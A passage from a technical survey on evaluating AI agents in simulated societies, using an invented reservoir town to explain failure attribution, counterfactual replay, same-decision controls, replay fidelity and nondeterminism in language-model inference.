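Li and Tao point out that researchers often don't state the design choices that can dominate a simulation's results. When agents interact mainly through text, a message may be both a statement and an action, so the course of events can depend on phrasing and on who speaks first. What the agents know at the start can matter just as much. Researchers commonly write the whole scenario into every agent's prompt, so they all learn of a new rule at the same moment, whereas real people hear about it at different times or never. If every household in the reservoir town learned of a coming shortage in week 1, a rush for water might follow that had little to do with the overseer's quotas.

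Some evidence suggests that these problems are common. Zhou and colleagues audited 42 simulation studies and could assess 34 of them against six principles, including that agents should have varied profiles, really interact, keep a memory and not receive instructions that dictate the result. Only three studies met all six. When Zhou and colleagues repeated five published experiments using these principles, the reported group effects often vanished or reversed. Language models could also often identify the experiment from their instructions, and a model that recognizes a famous dilemma may reproduce the known answer.

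The main reply is that researchers can measure this sensitivity and limit their claims accordingly. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, accept that results depend on design, but say the same is true of every empirical method and that other fields have developed standard checks for it. In response to the objection that testing everything takes too much work, they say the number of checks should depend on the claim, from a few for a study that only suggests a hypothesis to many for one that recommends a policy. They advise varying the features most closely connected to the claimed mechanism, trying several settings of each, and using more than one family of models before making general claims.

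Li and Tao recommend much the same tests, including varying the random seed, rewording the prompts and breaking down the variance. They are more cautious about what passing these tests would prove, because they regard a simulation's results as only consequences of the assumptions built into it.

This is less of a problem for someone evaluating an overseer than for someone using a simulated town to predict a real one. The evaluator can limit the claim to the simulated town and needs only the comparison between policies to hold under reasonable changes to the design. But robustness tests can give different results in different studies. In the position paper by Ye and colleagues, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts at a time instead of five significantly raised the index of engagement with like-minded agents, from 0.247 to 0.277. In the later study of the same kind of network, the same change moved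 the index by 0.001. How often the agents were active had no significant effect in the first paper but a clear one in the second. A single test showing no effect is therefore weak grounds for ignoring a design feature.

An evaluator can quantify the remaining doubt by listing the acceptable designs and drawing from the list at random. Suppose the overseer is riskier than the fixed rule in all 20 designs drawn, with enough runs in each to be confident of the ranking. The ranking could still be different in up to about 14% of the designs on the list, by the same calculation as for 20 runs without a failure. This figure does not cover designs missing from the list.

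## Replaying a run to find the decisive decision

Comparing policies can show that the overseer made a dry reservoir more likely, but not which of its 52 quotas caused one in a particular run. The easiest way to look for the decisive quota is to read the run's *transcript*, the log of what every agent wrote and did, or to have a language model read it. AI researchers call this task *failure attribution*, which means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failure.

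### What reading a transcript can show

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tested language models as judges of failed runs by teams of AI agents. The best accuracy was 53.5% in identifying the responsible agent and only 14.2% in identifying the decisive step.

Missing information explains part of this. The Who&When transcripts contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the 184 failures in Who&When from these transcripts. They then built TraceElephant, a benchmark with complete records of 220 failures. A judge that could search those records identified the responsible agent with 65.9% accuracy on average and the decisive step with 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy for the step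 fell to 17%.

Chen and colleagues also let the judge rerun the system from a suspected step and test changes, which raised its accuracy at identifying the decisive step to 33.3%. That is six more correct answers out of 220, so it is weak evidence that rerunning helped. The reruns may have been too short to help much, since they covered only three further steps, according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*.

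Accuracy here means agreement with human experts, who often disagree with each other about which step was decisive. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several plausible causes, and that language models look bad at attribution largely because benchmarks accept only one answer.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids the problem by creating failures with a known cause. Its pipeline replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, injects one error and lets the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the pipeline keeps only the runs in which the error turned success into failure. It produced 12,326 such failures. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested three judges on 311 of them, all from one agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%.

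These errors are unusually easy to spot, though. A simple classifier found the faulty step in all 311 runs, even though it read the words of each step separately and so could not check one step against another. Small models trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7%. They had learned that the agent's written reasoning stopped after the injected error, and their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the later steps. A high score on these runs therefore doesn't prove that a judge has traced a cause.

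Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested such judgments most directly in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They took 47 failed runs of an agent that repairs software and asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each. They then restarted the agent at least 16 times from just before each of 95 marked steps and at least 16 times from just after it. At 64 of those steps, the agent was no less likely to succeed after the supposed mistake than before it. So few restarts could miss a real drop of a few percentage points in the success rate, but only four steps showed a drop of 20 points or more. The two newest models also marked a mistake in eight of ten runs that had succeeded.

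Reading a finished transcript is not enough because, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain, it cannot distinguish what caused the failure from what merely happened alongside it. Hindsight makes this worse, since a judge usually sees the whole run, including how it ended. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) points out that everything after a step is partly a consequence of that step, so judging the step in light of what followed biases the verdict.

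### Restoring a run and deciding again

The alternative is *counterfactual replay*, which means restoring the run at a chosen moment, changing one thing and running it forward again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a five-step method and an open-source program for doing this with a single AI agent.

1. Record the run, including the exact state from which the agent made each decision: its instructions, its tools and its full message history.
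2. Choose a decision, restore the state just before it, and hold all earlier decisions at what they actually were.
3. Intervene on the chosen decision.
4. Let the agent continue to the end many times, making every later decision afresh each time.
5. Score each ending, and compare the share of bad endings with what happened in the original run, with a confidence interval.

For a simulated society, the saved state also has to include the world and everyone in it, such as the water level and what each household remembers. Errors in the restored state make the comparison less reliable, so the evaluator has to measure how accurate that state is.

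Shah's program offers five interventions. The examples from the reservoir town are invented.

| Intervention | What changes | Example in the reservoir town |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the action | The same policy decides again from the same state | The overseer sets the week-31 quota again |
| Force an action | The evaluator picks the decision | The evaluator halves the week-31 quota |
| Replace an observation | The agent receives a different result after acting | The overseer gets a lower meter reading |
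| Edit the context | The agent sees a different history | The overseer's records omit the complaints of week 20 |
| Change the policy | Another model decides from here on | A different model governs from week 31 |

Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that editing an agent's context measures only the effect of what the agent is shown, and that measuring a mistake's full effect requires going back to before it happened. If the evaluator deletes an old mistake from the overseer's records in week 31, the water lost through that mistake is still gone. What an agent is shown can still matter a great deal. They cite an experiment with repeated social dilemmas in which researchers replaced nearly all of the 80 rounds that agents remembered with invented cooperative ones, and one model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%.

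### Why early decisions always seem to matter

Shah bases attribution on redrawing, in which the same policy makes a decision again and nothing else is deliberately changed. But every later decision is also new. If the evaluator redraws the overseer's quota for week 2 in a run where the reservoir ran dry, the rest of the year has new rain, new household choices and 50 new quotas. Since the overseer's reservoir survives in about 30% of runs, it will survive in about 30% of these continuations too, even if the week-2 quota made no difference. Compared with the original run, the irrelevant quota then appears to raise survival by about 30 percentage points.

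Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, proves that this can make a useless step look exactly as important as the decisive one. The proof uses an artificial agent with four steps, numbered 0 to 3, each of which produces a 0 or a 1. Steps 0, 1 and 2 are coin tosses. Step 3 copies step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite. The outcome is

y = 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₃,

where a₁ and a₃ are the results of steps 1 and 3. Steps 0 and 2 have no effect on it.

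In one run, steps 1 and 3 both produced a 1, so y = 1. Redrawing step 0 or step 1 lowers the average outcome to 0.5, because redrawing step 0 also redraws step 1. Redrawing step 2 or step 3 lowers it to 0.95. More continuations would not distinguish the steps within either pair, because their effects are equal.

Shah's solution is to look for the *point of commitment*, the latest step whose measured effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Deciding again at a later step no longer rescues the run. An early, irrelevant step may show an effect, but the rule does not select it if a later step also shows one.

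Shah checked the rule on a synthetic three-step model in which the middle step decided the outcome. It picked the middle step, and redrawing the step after that had no significant effect. In a second model, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and the steps' separate effects added up to more than the total effect. Dividing credit between interacting decisions therefore needs a different method.

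These checks are useful, but they cover an easier case than a society. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools that always respond the same way, so the only randomness is in the agent's own decisions. In the reservoir town, redrawing an irrelevant quota in week 40 would also redraw the rain from that week on. If the new rain saved a few reservoirs, the rule could mark week 40 as the point of commitment even though no quota mattered by then. The result also depends on the number of continuations, because with more of them the rule can detect smaller effects in later weeks.

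The point of commitment can also differ from the decision that did the damage. Mahale applied Shah's rule to 60 runs of the four-step agent, and it picked step 3 every time. Mahale's own method redraws one step but gives all later steps the same random noise as in the original run. By that measure, step 1 had the largest effect in 52 of the 60 runs. Mahale does not consider either answer wrong, since step 3 was the last chance to change the outcome and step 1 made most of the difference.

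Reusing the noise has the advantage of giving the two useless steps an effect of exactly zero. But a step that gets a zero isn't necessarily useless. In about one run in ten, step 3 does the opposite of step 1, so the two halves of the outcome cancel and step 1 also gets a zero.

### The same-decision control

An evaluator can separate the effect of a decision from the luck that followed it by adding a *same-decision control*, a second set of continuations in which the agent repeats its actual decision and only later events can differ.

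Suppose the evaluator of the invented town suspects that the week-31 quota caused one run to end dry. They restore the town to the moment before the overseer set that quota and run 50 continuations of each kind to the end of the year.

| Week-31 quota | Later events | Continuations that end dry, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Decided again | New | 38 (76%) |
| Kept as it was | New | 46 (92%) |

The original run, with the actual quota and the actual later events, ended dry. When the overseer kept the same quota, four of the 50 reservoirs survived, a failure rate of 92%. The top row's rate is 76%, so the week-31 quota added 92 − 76 = 16 points of risk. An evaluator with only the top row would compare 76% with the original run's certain failure and attribute all 24 points to the quota, including the 8 that came from bad luck afterward.

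That luck includes the rain, the households, and the random part of the overseer's later quotas. If the evaluator suspects that one of those quotas was decisive, they can test it the same way.

The 95% interval for the quota's effect is

0.16 ± 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24/50 + 0.92 × 0.08/50),

or about 2 to 30 points. Fisher's test is slightly more cautious and gives p ≈ 0.054, so this is suggestive evidence rather than proof. By the rough formula for comparing two rates, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 16 points takes about 79 continuations of each kind.

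The control also solves the problem with Mahale's agent. If the agent keeps its actual result at step 1 and redraws everything later, the average outcome is 0.95, compared with 0.5 if it redraws step 1 as well, so the effect of step 1 is 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.05 for step 3 and zero for steps 0 and 2. The four effects add up to 0.5, which is how far this run's outcome was above average.

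Shen and colleagues use this property to measure a whole run. They write V(hₜ) for the agent's chance of success after step t, given the history hₜ up to that point. The loss at step t is

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ).

The losses over a failed run add up to the agent's initial chance of success, so each step has a share of the failure, and a step that improved the agent's chances has a negative share. In the experiments, hₜ includes the environment's response to step t. An evaluator who compared the town at the start of week 31 with the town at the start of week 32 would therefore attribute the effect of that week's rain to the quota. To avoid this, the continuations that keep the quota must begin immediately after the overseer sets it.

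*TRACER* (2026), which studies how much of each tool's output an AI agent should keep in its memory, gives a practical example of the control. It compares replays of the agent from one saved state, some with the actual decision and some with one setting changed, and uses the same three seeds for both.

Without an unchanged replay as a control, a run that succeeds by chance can look like one that was repaired. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failures of multi-agent systems. When they reran the tasks from the beginning, the original failure came back in 67.97% of executions. When they held the earlier steps fixed and changed nothing, it came back in 80.78%. The original failure therefore did not recur in almost a fifth of the unchanged replays, although some of those runs may have failed in another way.

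The same caution applies to the injected errors in *Who&When Pro*. If an agent sometimes fails from a given point even without an injected error, keeping the runs that failed after an injection will also keep some failures that the error did not cause.

These continuations measure how much the week-31 quota raised the risk, given the conditions that week. To learn whether a different quota would have saved this reservoir in the weather that actually followed, the evaluator has to keep the later random events the same, as in the paired runs. If the autumn was exceptionally dry, the quota may have added 16 points of risk and still made no difference to this reservoir.

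### Redrawing, forcing and replacing

Redrawing compares a decision with what the same overseer would usually have done. It can find a quota that was unusually bad for that overseer, but it misses bad decisions that the overseer makes routinely.

Suppose the overseer only ever chooses between a generous quota and a strict one in week 31. It actually chose the generous one, after which 92% of reservoirs run dry. If it would choose the strict quota half the time, and redrawing gives 76% on average, then 60% must run dry after the strict quota, because 0.5 × 92 + 0.5 × 60 = 76. Forcing the strict quota therefore lowers the risk by 32 points, twice as much as redrawing does. In general, with two possible decisions,

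effect of redrawing = c × effect of forcing the other decision,

where c is the chance that the overseer decides differently the second time. If the overseer chose the strict quota only 10% of the time, redrawing would show an effect of about 3 points. If it always chose the generous quota, redrawing would show no effect, although the quota would be just as harmful as before. A consistently bad policy can look blameless under this test.

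Mahale recommends reporting how often the redrawn decision differs from the original. If it never differs, the test hasn't tried an alternative, so an effect of zero doesn't show that the decision was unimportant.

In practice, agents often fail a task on every run. Shen and colleagues gave their agent 150 software tasks and ran each one eight times. The agent failed all eight runs on 28 of the tasks, and a weaker agent failed all eight on 65. They left these tasks out because when an agent has almost no chance of success at the start, no step can lower that chance by much.

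The same limitation applies to the reservoir town. If the dry run began with the overseer's usual 70% risk, the changes in risk over the year add up to the remaining 30 points. The risk rose by 6 points over the first 30 weeks, by 16 with the week-31 quota and by 8 afterwards. These changes don't explain why the overseer's usual risk is 70% when the fixed rule's is 30%.

Forcing a better decision reveals harm that redrawing the original one misses. *AgenTracer* (2026) uses replays to label failed runs, and Shah describes its method as replacing an agent's action with a correct one. Like a reference policy, the better decision should rely only on what the overseer could have known at the time. The overseer may undo the forced decision, leaving it with little effect. If the evaluator halves the quota in week 31 and the overseer doubles it in week 32, the forced cut will save little water, but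 that does not show that the policy was harmless.

Replacing the model from week 31 onward deals with this, since the replacement also makes all the later decisions. The result reflects the replacement's policy for the rest of the year, so the evaluator cannot credit it to the week-31 quota. The replay can also show whether the town could still have been saved at that point. If the reservoir runs dry even under the best policy found, the cause probably lies before week 31, in earlier quotas or in the weather. Replacing the model in week 1 makes the replay an ordinary comparison of policies from the same starting state.

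### Searching a whole run

Usually nobody knows in advance which week to suspect. Testing all 52 quotas with 50 continuations of each kind would take 5,200 continuations, about as much computing as running 2,650 full years. At the usual 5% threshold, it would also produce two or three false alarms even if no quota mattered.

Shen and colleagues reduce the computation by searching in stages. They run eight continuations from about every fifth step, look for the largest falls in the chance of success, and keep halving the interval until they reach a single step. Then they raise the number of continuations on each side of that step to 32. Including tests of the judges' answers, each failed run took an average of 331 continuations, and all 47 runs took 15,576.

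Extra continuations are needed because the largest of many noisy differences is usually an overestimate. In 34 of the 47 runs, the fall that Shen and colleagues had picked shrank when they added continuations, and another, less thoroughly tested fall became the largest. They also tested their search on simulated runs based on the measured curves, where they knew the right answer. It found the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time.

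Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the step the search identified as decisive, but some of the other 181 may have been right, because the search often misses the exact step. The restarts on either side of the marked steps are better evidence against the judges, because they do not depend on locating the decisive step.

The point of no return, as Shen and colleagues call it, is a more dependable measure. It is the earliest step from which they can be confident that the chance of success stays below 15%. If 24 continuations from a step all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success is about 10%, which is below that threshold. They found such a point in all 47 runs. The point of commitment, by contrast, is the last decision that still mattered, and it may come when the chance of success is already small.

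In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the total loss in the agent's chance of success. The chance fell gradually over many steps, as a town's might if every quota were slightly too generous. In the other 17 runs, one step accounted for at least half of the loss. The largest loss typically came a little over a quarter of the way through, often at a step that looked harmless. In one run, the agent searched for some code at step 6 and settled on the wrong part of the program. Nine of 32 continuations from before that step succeeded, but none of 32 from after it did.

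An evaluator can also use a prediction that takes little compute to choose which weeks to test with replays. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, trained a model to predict which events in a transcript would have the largest effects. For kinds of transcript it had not seen in training, its top five predictions included 93% of the events that replaying would have ranked highest. Their replays deleted events and had no randomness, so the model may do worse at finding a decision whose effect is a change in risk. Even with a good prediction, the evaluator still has to run both kinds of continuation for each week on the shortened list.

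## Checking that a replay is faithful

The replays from week 31 are evidence about the original run only if the restored town matches the town as it was that week. If the evaluator restores the water level but loses the households' memories, the failure rates of 92% and 76% are for a different town. To check, the evaluator can restore the run, change nothing, and measure how often the restored run agrees with the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this rate of agreement a *replay certificate*. None of the earlier replay methods they examined, including Shah's and the one behind *Who&When Pro*, reports one.

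### What a saved state must contain

A saved state has to include everything that can affect what happens next. In the invented reservoir town, that means at least the following.

| What to save | Example in the town | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the world | The water level and the season | The new quota applies to the wrong amount of water |
| Each agent's history and memory | What household 12 remembers of the last shortage | Households behave as if the shortage never happened |
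| Pending actions | An appeal the overseer has not answered yet | The appeal disappears |
| Replies from tools and networks | The forecast that an outside service sent in week 30 | The service sends a newer forecast |
| The position of every random stream | How many random numbers the program has used so far | Different rain falls in week 32 |

Event-keyed random numbers make the last item easy, because they have no position to remember.

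The evaluator also has to confirm that the restored data took effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps for testing AI agents, but the program kept using the data already in memory. It gave no error message, and they noticed only because they compared the restored state with the saved one.

### Copies that agree with one another but not with the original

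In their main experiment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a test environment in which an agent's tool calls fail at random. A fixed program, rather than a language model, chose every action and retried failed calls. The researchers saved the environment's state at 24 points and restored each saved state several times. Every restored copy had the same *hash* as the original. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it almost certainly changes if any of the data changes.

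| Chance that a tool call fails | Restored copies agreed with one another | Restored copies departed from the original run | Departed once the random stream's position was saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 of 24 states | 9 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| 20% | 24 of 24 states | 20 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The program generated every tool failure from a single stream of random numbers. The original run had used part of that stream when its state was saved, but the saved state did not record how much. Because every copy restarted the stream from the beginning, the copies agreed with one another but had different tool failures from the original.

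Agreement among copies therefore doesn't show that they match the original. In these seemingly perfect copies, 38% and 83% of the states departed from the original run. The copies were hardly more faithful than they would have been if they had met completely unrelated failures, when the figures would have been about 45% and 84%.

Comparing only the final results would have missed the problem. Because the fixed program kept retrying until each call succeeded, every copy received the same final grade as the original. In the reservoir town, 92% of continuations with the actual week-31 quota end dry, so two continuations with unrelated weather would still end the same way 0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 85% of the time. The evaluator should also compare the weekly water levels, quotas and household decisions.

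A lost stream position could also ruin the same-decision control. If all 50 copies restarted the stream at the same place and the agents' answers were repeatable, the evaluator would count one continuation 50 times. Each continuation meant to include new events needs its own seed.

The 24 states covered a planned set of conditions and were not a random sample, so the rates of 9 and 20 out of 24 do not estimate how often other replay programs fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp added the version reported here, which uses a separate seed for each state, after seeing results from a version with one seed for all states. The lesson is the same in both versions, since 18 and 24 states departed from the original in the earlier one. We cannot tell from this experiment how much such an error would change a language model's decisions.

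### Why a language model may answer differently

An evaluator can save everything in their own program and still not control a language model that runs on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model again with the same seed, and none of the four answers they could compare matched the original. On a system they controlled, all 34 answers matched.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation at temperature 0 mainly to the way servers group requests. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Other traffic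 can therefore slightly change the model's scores for the next token, which can change the token it picks when the top two scores are nearly equal.

Thinking Machines Lab gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. With *batch-invariant* calculations, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, the improved batch-invariant version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

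Later work has made reproducible serving much faster. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) served two open-weight models reproducibly with only 4% to 17% more time per token than normal. The deterministic modes built into the serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. Without these protections, changing only the server's load changed a model's answer on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The reservoir town's households and overseer make 2,652 weekly decisions a year. If those decisions changed at the same rate, about 66 a year would differ between two otherwise identical runs, and any of them could, through feedback, change the later course of the run.

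Running a model locally lets the evaluator use these methods but does not guarantee identical answers. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same request to a model on their own hardware, one at a time, and still got different answers. The variation stopped when they switched off one component of the chip maker's software. At one step, a token's score had changed from 24.625 to 24.5, enough to put another token ahead of it.

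Reproducibility also depends on keeping the hardware and software setup the same. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) guarantees identical answers regardless of other traffic, including at higher temperatures, because it ties the random stream to each request. The guarantee does not cover changes in the hardware, the software version, the number format or the way the model is split across chips, so the evaluator should record all four with the run.

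Evaluators have less control over hosted models. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) ran the methods under comparison on the same day and repeated the work with an open-weight model to limit the effect of silent model updates. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, but that an intermediary service accepted requests containing the setting and gave no warning, so an evaluator who asks for temperature 0 may not get it.

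Even with a hosted model, the evaluator can exactly reproduce a run up to the intervention by recording all the model's answers and replaying them. After that, the agents receive new inputs, so the model has to generate new answers.

### Exact replay and equal distributions

A faithful replay can mean either of two things. In an *exact replay*, the restored run repeats everything that happened in the original. If S is the original state, S′ the restored one and u the noise that followed, then the history h satisfies

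h(S′, u) = h(S, u).

*Equality of distributions* requires only that outcomes be equally likely from both states, even if individual runs differ. For the reservoir, this means

P(dry | S′) = P(dry | S).

An evaluator can show that the week-31 quota added 16 points of risk if replays match the original run in distribution. To show that a stricter quota would have saved this reservoir in the weather that actually followed, the evaluator needs exact replay, which keeps the later random events the same. If the households use a hosted model whose answers can't be reproduced exactly, the evaluator can usually support only claims about risk.

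Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that two sets of continuations from the same restored copy can be compared fairly even if the copy is wrong, but the result then describes the copy. If restoring the town erased the households' memory of a shortage, the 16 points might be accurate for a town without that memory but wrong for the original.

It is hard to test whether the distributions are equal because the original run provides only one continuation. The evaluator can get more by independently rebuilding the week-31 state, which means running the first 30 weeks again with the recorded answers, and then starting many continuations from there. In the experiment with random tool failures, the states Pakhomov and Nijkamp rebuilt this way matched the original run in all 24 cases.

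### Running the controls

Before looking at any changed replays, the evaluator can test the replay method in four steps.

1. Choose what to compare and the largest discrepancy to accept.
2. Restore the run without changes and compare it with the original, or with an independently rebuilt state.
3. Plant a known difference and confirm that the comparison detects it.
4. Run unchanged replays alongside the changed ones, under the same conditions.

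For exact replay, the evaluator might accept no mismatches. For equality of distributions, the margin of acceptable difference should be small compared with the effect in question. Five points would be reasonable for the 16-point effect of the week-31 quota. The whole confidence interval for the difference between the restored and rebuilt towns has to lie within this margin, so finding no significant difference is not enough.

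This can take more runs than the experiment itself. With a failure rate of 92% and 50 continuations from each state, the interval extends

1.96 × √(2 × 0.92 × 0.08/50) ≈ 0.11

on either side of the estimate, or 11 points. To bring that down to five points, the evaluator would need about 226 continuations from each state, and more if the two observed rates were not exactly equal.

The planted difference shows whether the check can detect a mismatch. Pakhomov and Nijkamp made three small changes, such as deleting the last message, to each of 15 saved states, and their hash check caught all 45. But copies with the wrong stream position also passed the check, because the hash covers only what the program saved. The evaluator should therefore also plant a difference outside the saved data, such as by drawing one extra random number before the run continues, and see whether comparing the run with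 the original reveals it.

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) shows why the unchanged replays matter. Seven agents played 30 games of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles talk and then vote to eliminate one another. The program saved the game at the start of each day. The researchers then replayed each day with one player's speeches reworded to be simpler, more complex, blunter or more polite, but with the same content.

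For every player they studied, they also ran two replays of each day without rewording. To reduce noise, all replays of a day shared stored model answers up to the first reworded speech. From that speech on, every replay, including the unchanged ones, used new answers.

In the unchanged replays, 14% to 16% of the other players' votes differed from the original game. With simpler wording, about 16% differed, compared with 14% in the matching controls. The estimated effect of simpler wording was therefore only two percentage points and compatible with zero, but an evaluator without the controls could have attributed all the changed votes to it. Simpler and more complex wording each changed about four percentage points more votes than a neutral paraphrase did, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Li and colleagues treated each game as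 one unit in these tests.

### What a matching replay can miss

How faithful a replay looks depends on what the evaluator compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed AppWorld runs by an agent that used a 2024 version of GPT-4o. They executed the agent's recorded code without calling the model again, so only the simulated world could behave differently. They replayed each run four times, twice with the settings its creators had declared and twice while also resetting the random number generator before every step, for a total of 284 replays. Under each setup, a run counted as a match only if both replays matched.

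| What had to match | Runs matched with declared settings, out of 71 | Runs matched with the generator reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test result | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test result | 66 | 70 |
| Test result only | 70 | 70 |

Resetting the generator appears to let 26 more runs pass the strictest standard, four more pass the middle one and no more pass the weakest. Most of the failures under the strictest standard came from differences in the printed text of login tokens, the codes that prove a user has logged in. These differences rarely affected the final database, but a live agent would read the different text and might act on it. In the four runs that failed the middle standard, the phone app's database differed, even though the test result was the same.

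Passing the strictest standard was not always enough either. In one run, both kinds of replay passed every check and ended with identical database contents, but their random generators were at different positions. When Liu and Lu then sent both the same password-reset request, the replies matched but the databases now differed. The difference disappeared when they set the two generators to the same position.

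Hidden login tokens had a more serious effect in the same run. Repeated logins produced 20 different tokens with the declared settings, but the same token every time when the generator was reset. Liu and Lu ran a short program that logged out and then tried to use the first token to create a playlist. This worked with the declared settings, but the replay with the reset generator refused the request because logging out had cancelled the shared token. A replay can therefore match on everything the evaluator compared up to week 31 and still go wrong when the intervention uses something that was not compared. Liu and Lu wrote these test programs themselves, so the results do not show how often an agent would run into such a difference.

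Resetting the generator before every step could give every week in the reservoir town the same random numbers, and therefore the same random part of the rain. For this reason it is not a general solution, and Liu and Lu do not recommend it as one. Saving the stream's position avoids this repetition.

Scoring a run can also disturb the comparison. When Liu and Lu exported the database changes after running AppWorld's tests instead of before, the number of matching runs fell from 42 to 35 with the declared settings and from 68 to 58 with resetting. The tests had changed which database the export program read. An evaluator should save the final state before scoring it.

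Discarding every run that fails to replay can bias the remaining sample. With the declared settings, only four of the 24 runs with at least 20 steps matched by the strictest standard, and none of the 20 that used several apps did. An evaluator who kept only the matching runs would mostly study short, simple failures. Liu and Lu did not measure whether this would change conclusions about the causes of failure, but a simulated year with 50 households is much more like the runs the evaluator would discard.

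## Tracing an effect through other agents and through the world

Replaying week 31 can show that a decision made a dry reservoir more likely, but not how the harm came about. Suppose the overseer in the invented reservoir town can also open a sluice to send water to farms downstream. It does this in week 31, and the reservoir later runs dry. The release lowered the water level directly, but it also alarmed households, who started hoarding water. The town should limit releases if the release alone emptied the reservoir, but if the hoarding did, the same release might have been harmless with a clear announcement beforehand.

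An evaluator who ignores how a decision led to an outcome can also misjudge the alternatives. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI that suggests treatments to a clinician, who can override it. After a bad outcome, a different suggestion may look better only because the clinician would have overridden it.

### Four versions of one run

Triantafyllou and colleagues separate the two routes by comparing versions of a run in which the world responds to one decision and the agents respond to another. The noise is the same in every version.

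| | Later choices as they were | Later choices as they would have been after the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual decision acts on the world** | Y₀₀ | Y₀₁ |
| **Alternative decision acts on the world** | Y₁₀ | Y₁₁ |

Y₀₀ is the recorded outcome. The other three are expected outcomes, given everything recorded in the run. Four effects follow from them.

- The *total counterfactual effect* is Y₁₁ − Y₀₀. The decision changes, and the agents and the world both respond.
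- The *total agent-specific effect* is Y₀₁ − Y₀₀. The actual decision still acts on the world, but every agent later chooses as it would have chosen after the alternative.
- The *state-specific effect* is Y₁₀ − Y₀₀. The alternative acts on the world, but every later choice stays as it was.
- The *reverse state-specific effect* is Y₀₁ − Y₁₁. It starts from the run with the alternative and undoes only the direct change to the world, while the agents keep their new choices.

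The theorem of Triantafyllou and colleagues is that the total effect equals the agent-specific effect minus the reverse state-specific effect:

Y₁₁ − Y₀₀ = (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) − (Y₀₁ − Y₁₁).

The proof is short, because Y₀₁ cancels.

The agent-specific effect and the ordinary state-specific effect can't simply be added to get the total effect when the two routes interact. Suppose the reservoir has 15 units of water to spare, and the release and the hoarding each take 10. Count a surviving reservoir as 1 and a dry one as 0. If the overseer had kept the sluice shut, nobody would have hoarded and the reservoir would have survived, so the total effect is 1. With the release but no hoarding, the reservoir would also have survived, so the agent-specific effect is 1. With the hoarding but no release, it would again have survived, so the state-specific effect is also 1, and the sum of the two is twice the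 total effect.

The theorem gives 1 − 0 = 1, which is the right total, but it attributes the whole effect to the households' response. The evaluator could instead go through Y₁₀, changing the world first and the choices second, and would then attribute the whole effect to the water. The run gives no reason to prefer either order. It is more useful to know that preventing either the release or the hoarding would have been enough, and the evaluator can see this only by looking at all four outcomes.

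### The sepsis case

In the sepsis simulator, an AI recommends one of eight treatments each round, and a clinician accepts or overrides the recommendation. In the failed case described earlier, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. The 82% chance of success was for giving vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, instead of ventilation.

Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate an agent-specific effect of 0.374. In other words, if the patient had still received ventilation at step 10, but the clinician and the AI had later acted as they would have after vasopressors, the treatment would have succeeded about 37% of the time. The reverse state-specific effect is −0.446, so

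0.82 = 0.374 − (−0.446).

They therefore attribute 45.6% of the effect to the later choices of the clinician and the AI and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition. These percentages come from changing the choices first and could differ if the order were reversed.

They also divide the state part among the later time steps, according to how much the noise at each step adds to the uncertainty about the effect. Almost all of it falls on step 13. An investigator can use this to decide which moment to examine, but each step's portion is still a share of variance and has the same weakness as a measure of responsibility.

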